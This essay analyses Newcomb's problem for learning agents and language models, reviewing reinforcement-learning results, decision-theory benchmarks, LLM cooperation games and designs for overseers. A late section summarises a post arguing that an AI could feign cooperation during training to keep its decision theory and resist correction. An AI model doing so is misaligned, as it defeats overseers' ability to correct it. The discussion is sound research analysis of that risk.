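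The predictor reads the new policy and almost certainly leaves the box empty. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. This single result lowers its average for two-boxing to about $981,200, and the agent goes back to one-boxing. Even if it finds the million in every later experiment with both boxes, it needs another 81 of them before two-boxing has the higher average again, which takes about 8,000 more plays. The agent therefore takes one box on nearly all its plays and usually finds it full.

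This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent never settles on a policy. Bell and colleagues also study such agents when experiments become ever rarer and the share of plays on which the agent takes each act approaches a limit. They show that if both acts keep a lasting share, always taking one must pay as much as always taking the other. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and always two-boxing pays $1,000, so one act must end up with practically all the plays. Bell and colleagues' conditions allow that act to be one-boxing, because two-boxing pays so little when the agent does it habitually.

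An agent that begins by two-boxing needs luck to learn one-boxing. Its two-boxing average is about $11,000, since the predictor fills the box 1% of the time. If the agent finds the million in one of its first 90 tries at one-boxing, its one-boxing average rises above that figure and it switches to one-boxing. The chance of this is about 60%.

The long-memory agent does better than the careful learner because its averages are misleading. It mostly one-boxed when the predictor expected one-boxing, but its average for two-boxing also includes times when the predictor expected two-boxing. The agent has pooled results from different conditions, like someone who compares the death rates of all gum-chewers and all abstainers. It profits from this mistake here, but it doesn't learn why one-boxing pays.

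### Comparing whole policies

A learner can find one-boxing more reliably if it keeps an average for each policy instead of each act. Under a policy that takes one box with probability p, the average over all plays is

p × 1,000,000p + (1 − p) × (1,000,000p + 1,000) = 999,000p + 1,000

The average reward rises steadily with p, so the best policy is to always take one box. If a search tries p = 0.5 for a while and then p = 0.6, its average reward will rise from $500,500 to $600,400, and it will keep increasing p.

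The rate of increase, 999,000, has two parts, and a value learner takes account of only the first. If p rises while the predictor's behaviour stays the same, the agent loses the contents of the open box more often, which contributes −1,000. The predictor's response to the new p then fills the closed box more often, which contributes +1,000,000.

Research on performative reinforcement learning has met the same difficulty in practical settings, such as a recommender system whose users change their habits in response to it. The standard method is repeated retraining, in which the designers release a policy, let the environment respond, find the best policy for the changed environment, and release that. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, explain that earlier methods aim at a "stable" policy, one that is best in the environment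 it creates, and that such a policy can be worse than the best one by a fixed amount. In Newcomb's problem, retraining would lead to two-boxing at the first step, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever share of the boxes is full, and it still does once the boxes are empty.

Chen and Huang instead estimate how reward changes when the policy and the environment change together. Their algorithm compares the results of slightly different policies, each in the environment that it produces. At p = 0.49 and p = 0.51, the average rewards would be $490,510 and $510,490. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives 999,000, which includes the effect of the predictor's response. Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm reaches the best policy in a reasonable number of steps if the environment changes smoothly and a bonus for varied behaviour is large enough compared with the environment's response.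 In Newcomb's problem, a large bonus of this kind would make the agent sometimes take both boxes.

Causalists have no reason to object to this. If the predictor reads each policy after the agent adopts it, adopting a one-boxing policy causes the box to be full, just as committing in advance does. Policy search also has the same limit as advance commitment. If the predictor examined the agent only once, before learning began, the search will find that two-boxing always pays $1,000 more.

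Whether policy search counts as a special component depends on why the agent has it. Engineers use policy search for ordinary tasks that usually don't involve predictors. An agent that already learned to walk or play games by comparing whole policies would need no addition to learn one-boxing. But an agent that rates single acts would have to start rating whole policies instead, and its rewards don't produce that change. Bell and colleagues mention earlier learners that assign values to policies and settle on the one with the highest evidential value. They also suggest that an agent could learn to estimate the reward of a policy it hasn't tried, though it's not yet clear how practical this is.

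### Environments that run a copy of the agent

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) examine environments that can run a copy of the agent and base rewards on what the copy does. They argue that an agent can do well across many such environments only if it considers how it would behave in situations it isn't in.

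In one of their environments, a button appears on a quarter of the turns, and the agent gets +1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns there is no button, and the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. Instead, the environment shows a copy of the agent the same history with a button added at the end. If the copy pushes the button, the real agent gets −1, and if it doesn't, the real agent gets +1.

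An agent that pushes with probability p averages 2p − 1 on turns with a button and 1 − 2p on turns without one. Since turns without a button are three times as common, its overall average is 0.5 − p. The best policy is never to push, which earns 0.5 a turn, even though each push raises the agent's reward on that turn by 2 points and doesn't reduce its later rewards.

Alexander and colleagues tested four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 turns and repeated the test with five sets of random numbers:

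| Agent | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|
| Always pushes (calculated) | −0.50 |
| A2C | −0.50 |
| DQN | −0.47 |
| Q-learning | −0.45 |
| PPO | −0.24 |
| Never pushes (calculated) | +0.50 |

Q-learning and DQN are value learners. A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly, but they credit each act with the rewards that follow it instead of comparing whole policies, which leaves out the policy's effect on the environment. PPO's score equals the average for an agent that pushes about 74% of the time.

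None of these agents could learn from the copy's experience, because the copy's choices don't appear in the real agent's record. A causal reasoner that suspected it was the copy could do better. The environment shows the copy a button three times as often as the real agent, so by the thirder's rule, a reasoner that sees a button is 75% likely to be the copy. Pushing would gain the real agent 2 points if the reasoner is real and lose it 2 if the reasoner is the copy, an expected loss of 1. A reasoner that cares about the real agent's reward therefore doesn't push. To work this out, it must know how the environment works, which the four learners didn't.

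Alexander and colleagues also tried a simple modification called a reality check. The modified agent checks its history, and if it finds an act it would not have taken, it repeats one fixed act from then on. This improved the scores of DQN and PPO in environments that give the copy a false history. It makes no difference in the button game, where the agent really took all of the copy's earlier acts.

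Alexander and colleagues say that writing Newcomb's problem as an environment of this type makes it clear that one-boxing is the optimal strategy. Two-boxers can accept this if "optimal" means the policy that earns the most.

### An agent with nothing to learn

A more recent program does take one box against a predictor that reads its policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes this agent, which follows infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose models can't fully describe their world. When the agent has no grounds for assigning probabilities to several models, it keeps them all and rates each policy by how well the policy does under the least favourable model.

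In this version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds $1 and the closed box holds $10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor with accuracy r expects one-boxing with probability p(2r − 1) + (1 − r). This equals p for a perfect predictor and one half for a predictor that guesses at random. The agent calculates the expected payoff for each value of p on a list and picks the best. Always one-boxing has an expected payoff of 10r and always two-boxing has one of 11 − 10r, so one-boxing wins when r is above 0.55. Over 1,000 simulated plays at each accuracy, the agent consistently chose the best policy above and below this threshold.

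But the agent didn't learn any of this from rewards. Aryal and colleagues gave it the whole payoff table, the predictor's accuracy and a rule for rating policies, and they say that "there is nothing to be learned" in this setting. The worst-case part of the theory made no difference either, because the agent already knew all the relevant facts and had no rival models to guard against. An ordinary program that calculated the expected payoff of each policy would have made the same choices.

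The experiment therefore confirms that rating policies leads to one-boxing when the agent has a correct model of how the predictor responds. Aryal and colleagues say that their agent chooses correctly for the right reason, unlike EDT, which also recommends one box here but can go wrong in similar problems. Their agent's model has the advantage of separating the effect of its policy from the effect of its act, but its designers supplied that separation. The agent does learn in another of their experiments, but that experiment has no predictor, and the agent has to discover which of two options gives the higher reward and whether one of them is a trap.

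### Agents that learn to predict themselves

An agent might instead learn how its choices are connected to the predictor's forecasts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Standard learning agents treat their policy as separate from the world, whereas these agents have beliefs about whole "universes", each containing the agent and its surroundings, and update those beliefs by the usual rules of probability. An agent's own actions can then be evidence about other agents.

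A simple agent playing Newcomb's game might start by considering two universes equally likely. In one, the forecast matches the agent's act 99% of the time because the predictor uses a program like the agent's. In the other, the forecast is a guess and matches half the time. Each match multiplies the odds of the first universe over the second by 1.98. After five matches in a row, the agent is about 97% sure that the predictor's program resembles its own.

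Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents' predictions become accurate if the true universe is among those the agents consider. This condition is hard to meet when several agents predict one another, because each agent's list must include universes containing the others. They construct a very large set of universes that meets it. They also show that a preference for simple explanations makes an agent expect others to resemble it, since a universe that uses one program twice has a shorter description than one that uses two unrelated programs.

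These agents choose by evidential reasoning. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, such an agent treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, so it cooperates. By the same rule, the agent that has seen five matches would take one box. It learned the connection from experience, but Meulemans and colleagues chose the rule for acting on it. They argue that the rule is rational for an agent that is part of the world it predicts. A causal reasoner could learn the same connection, make equally good predictions, and still take both boxes.

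Learning about itself could even lead the evidential agent away from one-boxing. Suppose the predictor reads only the agent's policy, and the agent learns that policy exactly, including how often it takes one box. Its choice in any one play then gives it no further evidence about the contents, so it calculates that two-boxing pays $1,000 more and takes both boxes, as Huttegger's introspective agent does.

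## What do language models choose, and is it a discovery?

An agent that learns from rewards can start with no information about predictors, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text from enormous collections of human writing, which include decades of argument about Newcomb's problem. This makes it hard to tell where a model's answer came from when someone asks whether it would take one box.

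### Separating skill from leaning

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and three colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents do. The current version, DTBench, has 537 questions, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Of these, 407 test capability and have right answers, which a second expert checked. Random guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 have no agreed right answer and test attitude, meaning whether a model leans towards CDT or EDT.

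*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reproduces examples of both capability and attitude questions. In one capability question, Alice is about to play Newcomb's problem with a transparent box, and the model must say whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. The answer depends on which decision theory she follows. If she follows EDT and can see the contents, she takes both boxes, and a predictor who foresees this leaves her only $1,000. Wearing the mask, she would take one box and get the million, so she should buy it. In one attitude question, two exact copies play the prisoner's dilemma. The first copy chooses before the second, but the second doesn't see the choice. EDT recommends cooperating, while CDT recommends defecting.

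The 2024 study found that models with higher capability scores were more likely to one-box. So were models that did better on general measures of ability: MMLU (an exam in many academic subjects) and Chatbot Arena (which ranks models by users' votes). This could happen even if all models leaned equally towards EDT, because stronger models might be better at working out what EDT recommends. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing models' answers to capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. General ability still helped predict a model's attitude after they controlled for how well it understood the scenario.

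### What newer models answer

A LessWrong user tested the models available in June 2025, and all of them took one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, another informal test on LessWrong, got the same result in early 2026 with three Chinese models (Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max) and four American ones (Gemini 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model was asked for its "personal answers to Newcomb's Box Problem and the Sleeping Beauty Problem" and its confidence in them. People are much more divided. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, two-boxing was the most popular answer, with about 39%, and large polls of other groups split roughly evenly.

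The prompt named the problem without describing it, so a model could answer from memory. A follow-up question, harder to answer from memory, was whether the model would change its answer if the million-dollar box held $1,001 instead. With that prize, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy is above 99.95%. At 99%, one-boxing is worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010, so EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend taking both.

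DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok calculated roughly the same values as DeepSeek and still took one. The post suggests that Grok was more principled, but no decision theory in the debate supports taking one box given those values. Grok seems more likely to have repeated a familiar answer regardless of its calculation. Claude also kept to one box, reasoning that a reliable predictor would still leave it with $1,001 instead of $1,000. That answer is consistent if the predictor is perfect, and the question didn't specify its accuracy.

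The post also tested the models on the smoking version of the gum problem. Qwen declined to give a personal answer, and the other six models chose to smoke. FDT gives this combination of answers, but so does EDT if the smoker already knows about her craving. The test used only a few conversations per model, and the models' stated confidence changed with slight changes in wording.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has reported more systematic results in its system cards, the testing and safety documents that accompany new models. Its April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7 again found that more capable models had attitudes "more favorable to EDT", as Kundu and colleagues quote it. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong commentary on the card, describes the trend as almost a straight line. However, Opus 4.7 says it doesn't endorse EDT when asked directly.

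The apparent conflict may come from the questions. Members of the DTBench team explained in the comments that EDT and FDT agree on almost all of them. The set has very few problems like the gum case, because defenders of EDT dispute what their theory recommends there. One team member reviewed the answers in which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, and sixteen were to questions that also test something else. In one of these, an AI assistant notices that a training program will make another agent behave more like a CDT agent, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. That counts as the CDT answer, though someone who rejects CDT could easily say the same.

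EDT and FDT agree on 13 of the remaining 17 questions. On two others they differ because FDT ignores some of what the agent has already learned, as in Parfit's desert case. These results don't show that Opus 4.7 is an FDT agent whose answers merely look like EDT, but too few of the questions separate the theories to show much either way.

Newer models choose FDT when asked directly which theory is correct. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a research note on LessWrong, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose it in all 100 runs.

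### Do models cooperate with players like themselves?

A model may endorse a decision theory without following it in a game. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other player gets none. The game tests much the same disagreement as Newcomb's problem, because the other player's choice can match the model's without being caused by it.

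Kundu and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points and said that the other player had the same information. They also gave the model a figure from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, meaning how similarly the two "reason and come to conclusions" about the same strategic problem. An earlier version of the prompt said only that the model was similar to its opponent, which led to several incompatible interpretations. They collected ten answers from each model at each similarity level.

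Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The similarity figure produced very different responses:

| Model | Cooperation as stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Never at 0%, always from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reaches 70% at 80% similarity, then falls to zero |
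| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every level, with a slow rise |

In many of their written calculations, the models treat the similarity figure b as the probability that the other player makes the same choice. If a player who doesn't match always defects, cooperating is worth 2b points on average and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better once b exceeds 50%. In some calculations, the models instead assume that a player who doesn't match does the opposite. Defecting is then worth b + 3(1 − b), which raises the threshold to 75%.

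In one run at 80%, Claude Haiku used the second calculation and cooperated, since cooperating came to 1.6 points and defecting to 1.4. In another run, at 100%, it treated its copy as an ordinary causal reasoner would. It reasoned that both players would see that defecting scores more points whatever the other does, so both would defect.

Changing the payoffs gives better evidence that some models work out their answers, because a memorised rule to cooperate with copies wouldn't adjust to them. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 points, and the lone defector's to 6, the first calculation's threshold fell to 20%. With rewards of 10 and 11, it fell to 10%. Under these payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once similarity reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and it made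 no real difference to what the models did.

Other changes were less reassuring. When the prompt described the same figures as differences instead of similarities, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference. The study also included four other games:

- In a public goods game with three players, only Gemini still cooperated at high rates from 60% similarity. DeepSeek and Gemma never exceeded 42%.
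- In the traveller's dilemma, where two sellers gain by undercutting each other, Gemma chose the cooperative price only at 100% similarity, and then about 60% of the time.
- In the stag hunt, where cooperation is worthwhile if the other player cooperates too, the models already cooperated often, and a low similarity figure put them off.
- In chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, the models usually gave way about 90% of the time without a similarity figure. Almost any figure made most of them give way more often.

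### What the similarity figure refers to

A similarity figure is a good reason to cooperate only if it helps predict how the other player will choose. In another experiment, Kundu and colleagues told the models that the figure came from a particular test, such as a personality questionnaire, a set of moral dilemmas, expert academic questions or the 2024 Newcomb-like questions. The choice of test made little difference to cooperation.

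In one control, the prompt said that the figure came from coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had generated for each player, so a match was no evidence about anyone's reasoning. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these figures as noise, though they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the match was 100%. Gemini and Claude responded to random matches much as they did to the other figures. In another control, Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when the prompt said that a score existed but wasn't available.

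Kundu and colleagues then measured real similarity between five of the models on four of the tests. They counted how often two models gave the same answers, and they had each model read another's answers and explanations and rate how similar the two were. On the expert academic questions, the models seldom agreed. When they played with the resulting low similarity scores, they earned an average of 1.02 points, which is almost complete defection. They rated each other as much more similar on the same questions than their answers justified, and when they played with those ratings, they earned 1.62.

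These controls matter for one-boxing because an evidential reasoner must distinguish good evidence from bad. An agent that cooperates because of a matching coin toss isn't following EDT or FDT. It is closer to the person who gives up gum because of the pooled death rates, but its reasoning is worse because the coins don't even correlate with the choice.

The models' written reasoning seldom mentions the other player's welfare. Kundu and colleagues used another model to check this reasoning for 17 kinds of justification, and the models' pursuit of their own points appeared throughout. "Superrationality" became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of the texts at high similarity. This is the argument that players who reason alike will choose alike and should each take this into account. Douglas Hofstadter popularised it in the 1980s, long before these models were trained.

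### Have the models just read the answer?

The note on Kimi shows how hard it is to disguise these problems. One of its prompts describes two vendors who must each hold or slash a price, and identifies the other vendor as another instance of the same model reading the same sheet. The prompt never mentions prisoners or boxes. At the first step of training, Kimi K2.6 still called it a prisoner's dilemma, compared it with Newcomb's problem, and cited Hofstadter. It also observed that such puzzles are often meant to elicit cooperation with a copy.

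Kimi's answer also depended on whose view the question mentioned. After the training the note describes, the model agreed in 18 of 20 runs that cooperating with a copy was irrational. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it answered no in all 20, after reasoning its way to the site's view.

The models may still be doing more than repeating their training data. That data also contains the arguments for two-boxing, which more philosophers accept, so exposure to the debate doesn't by itself explain why models so consistently choose one box. The data may include more from LessWrong than from philosophy journals, or the people who rated the models' answers during training may have preferred one-boxing. The models may also have compared the arguments and found the case for one-boxing better. Even then, they would have judged a solution other people found,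 whereas the 2010 commenter wanted to know whether a reasoner could find it without help.

For the same reason, the trend towards EDT among stronger models doesn't settle the dispute with two-boxers. The trend would be more impressive if those models had arrived at their view from causal reasoning alone.

### What happens when the score is real?

In most of these tests, the model's answer has no consequences for the model. The points in Kundu and colleagues' games exist only in the prompt. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an exception, an experiment in which the model's choices determined how training changed it.

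The researchers gave Kimi K2.6 32 prompts, each with a game against a copy of itself. If the model cooperated, it lost 1 point and the copy gained 2. For each prompt they collected 16 attempts, scored each by its average result against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If half the attempts in a large group cooperate, cooperators average 0 points and defectors 1, so the group's average is 0.5. Training therefore makes defection more likely, even though each attempt would earn 1 point if all cooperated and 0 if all defected.

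After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. The training contained no philosophical argument for CDT, so what training rewards can change a model's stated theory without giving it a better reason.

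But this was not a fair test of whether rewards lead a model to one-box. If all 16 attempts make the same choice, none scores above average and the training reinforces nothing, so universal cooperation has no advantage over universal defection, whatever the prompt says about points. Like the value learner that drifts into two-boxing, the training procedure compares single acts instead of whole policies. A commenter who generally prefers FDT thought even theories like it should probably recommend defecting here. The researchers also warn that they chose a very simple environment to make the effect easy to see, and that they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training.

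### Evidence that would count as discovery

The most direct test would be to train one model on text that leaves out the debate and a second on the same text with the debate restored. For the first model, researchers would have to remove discussions of Newcomb's problem, Hofstadter's argument and much of the writing about the prisoner's dilemma, while keeping ordinary material about causes, probability and prediction. If both models took one box against good predictors and two against guessers, and both chewed the gum, that would show that a model can make these choices without training on the debate. None of the studies above tried this. It would be expensive, and the filter could never be perfect, because people use a version of the argument whenever they ask a child what would happen if everybody did that.

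Unfamiliar problems are easier to produce, and researchers have already written some. Most DTBench questions are original, and the changed payoffs in Kundu and colleagues' games required new calculations. But a model can still draw the old comparison when a new story has a copy in it, as the pricing game shows. A better problem would give the model only facts, such as a log of past transactions, from which it could infer that something depends on its own decision procedure.

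The choices should also affect a real score. Neal argues that Newcomb problems with moderately good predictors are feasible, and a language model is easier to predict than a person because a tester can run it beforehand. But chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. If a model one-boxes in 90% of runs, two separate runs will agree 82% of the time, though the tester would be learning how the model tends to choose, not what it will choose in a particular run.

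Using the same random seed for both runs would make the choices match. The model could then reasonably suspect that it was in the first run, which would give even a causal reasoner a reason to take one box. To tell the theories apart, the tester would need a predictor that never runs the model on the problem, perhaps a separate program that forecasts the model's choice from its answers to other questions.

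## What should the designer of a reasoning system build in?

Unlike a player in front of the boxes, a system's designers choose before the prediction is made, so their choice can affect it. If the predictor is 99% accurate, they can expect a one-boxer to earn $990,000 and a two-boxer $11,000. Their decision causes the difference, so under CDT they should build the one-boxer, even if they would take both boxes themselves. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) notes that people who have found the right decision theory for themselves may want a different one in a machine, because CDT and EDT both recommend that their own followers switch to slightly different theories.

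One-boxers and two-boxers can therefore agree on much of the design. But every available way to produce the system they want relies on assumptions that could be false.

### Writing in a rule

The most direct method is to program the system to follow TDT or FDT. Nobody can yet do this in full, because FDT has no rule for deciding which processes count as running the agent's algorithm, or for working out what would follow if the algorithm returned something else. Designers would have to approximate both. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent should treat exact copies as fully under its control, and that this control should drop sharply for agents that are merely similar, but they don't know how to make this precise. Designers who choose FDT must also accept that, as Schwarz points out, it recommends one-boxing even when the boxes are transparent.

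A bad approximation could treat a mere correlation as control. One participant in *Open Thread September, Part 3* described a case where TDT may recommend punishing a wrongdoer although the punishment costs more than it will save, even counting the deterrence of others. TDT takes into account that the crime would have been more likely if the agent's algorithm didn't return "punish". Suppose a crime does 100 units of harm and punishing it costs 10. The expected cost of each disposition depends on whether potential offenders can tell what the agent would do:

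| | Agent punishes | Agent doesn't punish |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders can tell, and offend 10% or 50% of the time | 11 | 50 |
| Offenders can't tell, and offend 50% of the time | 55 | 50 |

In the second row, an agent that wrongly believes its disposition affects offenders loses 5 units and gains nothing. EDT would be easier to program than FDT, but an EDT system that knew only the pooled death rates would give up gum.

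An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) does whatever its earlier self would have committed to. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the advantage with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, so she will lose $1 each time she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, p stays at one half and she loses 25 cents each time. A UDT agent therefore hides even a low card.

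The drawback of updateless decision theory (UDT) is that the earlier self must foresee every situation the agent could face. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a system smaller than the world around it can't do this, because it will have to think of possibilities its earlier self didn't consider. Designers who build in UDT rely on the system's starting assumptions to cover problems they may not have imagined either.

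### Starting with a causal reasoner

Designers who don't trust any of these rules could build a causal reasoner and let it rewrite itself. But it would keep two-boxing against predictors that examined it before the rewrite. That could be a serious disadvantage for software, because anyone who kept an early version can use it to predict the later one's choices.

To avoid this, the designers could have the system rewrite itself before anyone outside the project sees the code. This would depend on their keeping the code secret until then. They would also have to let the system change its decision procedure, perhaps before they understood the one it would choose. To check the new program carefully enough to trust it, they would have to answer many of the questions about copies and predictors that they had hoped to leave to the system.

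### How an overseer can impose a decision theory

Designers can also influence how a system decides without writing a decision theory into it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a design in which an overseer scores each act and the agent chooses the act it expects to score best. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* suggests that this design "fails gracefully". If the overseer is apathetic and judges acts superficially, the agent will be half-hearted, but it won't aggressively pursue the wrong goal.

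In Oesterheld's model, the overseer scores an act by estimating how good the world is, given what she knows. If she follows EDT, she treats the act as evidence about the world and calculates E(U | a, o), the expected value given the act a and her observations o. If she follows CDT, she calculates E(U | do(a), o), which leaves out any evidence the act gives about its own causes. The agent can likewise follow either theory when it predicts its score, so the system contains two decision theories, which may conflict.

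Whether the agent's decision theory or the overseer's determines the choice depends on what the overseer can see. Suppose first that, in Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor (r = 0.99), she sees how much money the agent received. She has nothing left to estimate, so she gives one point per dollar whichever theory she follows. An evidential agent expects 990,000 points for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, so it takes one box. A causal agent that thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty expects 500,000 points for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing, so it takes both.

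Now suppose that someone secretly spends the money on the agent's goal, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. Her scores have to come from her own estimate:

| Overseer | Score for one-boxing | Score for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Follows EDT | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Follows CDT and thinks the box is 50% likely to be full | 500,000 | 501,000 |

The agent's own theory no longer matters. Its act causes its score, and the contents of the box don't affect the score at all. A causal agent with an evidential overseer takes one box because this causes it to receive 979,000 more points. An evidential agent with a causal overseer takes both boxes for the extra 1,000. Oesterheld proves that the pattern holds generally for these two kinds of problem:

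| What the overseer sees | Causal agent, evidential overseer | Evidential agent, causal overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The payoff | Both boxes | One box |
| Only the act | One box | Both boxes |

When a causal overseer sees only that the agent took both boxes, she believes that the closed box was probably empty and that the agent earned about $11,000 on average. If she awarded points to match her estimates, 11,000 for two-boxing and 990,000 for one-boxing, she would teach the agent to one-box. To make it take both boxes, she has to award 501,000 points for an act that she thinks earned about $11,000.

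### When the overseer sees a little of both

Most real overseers would see the act and also learn something about the result. Oesterheld doesn't work out these mixed cases, but his model makes it easy to do so for Newcomb's problem. Suppose an evidential overseer sees the act and also gets a report on whether the box was full, which is right 90% of the time. Her scores are approximately:

| Report | Score for one-boxing | Score for two-boxing |
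|---|---|---|
| Full | 998,900 | 84,300 |
| Empty | 916,700 | 2,100 |

One-boxing scores higher whatever the report contains, so by dominance reasoning a causal agent should now take one box, even though it can't change the report. This holds as long as the report is wrong at least about once in 100,000 times.

The result is the same with the theories reversed. A causal overseer who starts at 50% gives one-boxing 900,000 points after a report of "full" and 100,000 after "empty", and gives two-boxing 1,000 more in either case. But an evidential agent treats its choice as evidence about the report. It expects 813,600 points for one-boxing and 187,400 for two-boxing, so it takes one box. With a report like this, designers who want a two-boxer would need both the agent and the overseer to follow CDT. This fits Oesterheld's advice to align the two theories whenever the overseer looks at both the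 act and the world.

Designers who want the overseer's decision theory to determine the system's choices should have her score each act before she observes anything new about the world. As Oesterheld says, this makes the scores less accurate and may slow down learning. It also makes her mistakes harder to find, because the system will appear to work exactly as she intended. If she believes that the predictor is 99% accurate when it is really guessing, she will reward one-boxing and the system will lose $1,000 each time. By contrast, people would soon notice the poor work of the agent produced by Arbital's apathetic overseer.

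The model covers a single decision by an agent that already understands its situation and how the overseer assigns scores. It doesn't describe how an agent would learn these things, and Oesterheld left open which decision theory, if any, describes existing learning algorithms.

### Leaving the matter to training

Training could determine how a system decides without anyone choosing a decision theory for it. The result would depend on what the training compares. For example, Bell and colleagues proved that a value learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, which means two-boxing against a predictor that reads its policy.

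Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar problem with a job interview. An agent that sometimes acts at random, as an experiment, applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A random theft might pay well, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think one random theft is worth punishing. The agent could learn from such experiments that stealing is profitable. But if it became a regular thief, the interviewer would see this in the code and wouldn't hire it.

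*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have, and plays a large part in Claude's training. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, the blogger Zvi points out that the constitution doesn't explicitly discuss FDT, and considers this the most important place to improve it. He thinks future Claude models will need to follow some form of FDT. He thinks Anthropic should too, because Claude can observe how the company treats it and respond accordingly.

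The constitution generally favours good judgement over strict rules and decision procedures, partly because unexplained constraints tend to generalise less well. Anthropic could address this by explaining why it endorsed FDT, but it would then be training its models on a theory that even its defenders can't always apply, because they can't always calculate which action it recommends. Zvi is sure FDT is correct but says it has open problems. He also reports that Claude already calls FDT the correct theory when asked, so adding it to the constitution might change little about what the models say.

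Training might also fail to produce the theory that developers want. *Decision theory guarding is sufficient for scheming*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, adapts a familiar worry about goals. An AI that expects training to change its goal might pretend to cooperate so that it can keep the goal and pursue it later. The post argues that this could happen with decision theories too:

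1. The AI has a long-term goal and some initial decision theory.
2. It knows that training will change this theory, and its present theory implies that the change will make it worse at achieving the goal.
3. It therefore resists training until people put it to use.

A commenter objected that a causal reasoner is a poor example, because it would often choose to become more like an evidential one. The objection is correct for predictions made after the change. The reasoner would have grounds to resist training only if it also led the reasoner to one-box against predictors that had examined it before the change.

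The post gives no experimental evidence that any AI does this. It suggests that such resistance would appear later in training than resistance to a change of goals, because it takes more elaborate reasoning, but would be more likely to succeed. It also suggests that the problem will matter more as developers train AI systems to work together.

Developers may not have to settle on a decision theory now if they can change it later. According to the post, the main current plan for AI values is to get early powerful systems to accept correction, and to rely on this to solve the remaining problems. The same plan would cover decision theory, but only if the systems let people correct how they decide as well as what they value. The post leaves open how much harder this requirement makes the plan.

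### Do such problems matter in practice?

Designers could also keep CDT, either because they think two-boxing is right or because they expect the system never to meet a good predictor. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, says that Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor "never has faced and never will face any real person". Neal, who quotes this remark, disagrees, but he admits that practical, ethical and financial obstacles make it unlikely that anyone will set up the realistic scenarios he proposes.

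The 2010 commenter who asked about the special ingredient also thought extreme scenarios were an unreliable guide to the correct general form of decision theory, and he worried about wasting time on fictitious problems instead of real ones. He warned that others would exploit an agent that was too biased towards cooperation.

He was especially sceptical of "acausal trade", in which two agents that can never communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will do the same. Neither can enforce the deal, and many of the partners an agent might imagine would break it. The 2025 post takes such deals more seriously and warns that an AI with good values but an arbitrary decision theory could waste a large fraction of our resources by accepting pointless deals or refusing important ones.

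Participants in the thread replied that in Parfit's desert case, it is worth being someone who pays even if the driver is right only 75% of the time. They saw one-boxing against a perfect predictor as the limiting case of a theory that does well in realistic problems. This is a good answer to the complaint about perfect accuracy, but it doesn't show that designers should adopt a new theory, since a causal reasoner can also prepare for such a driver by committing in advance to pay.

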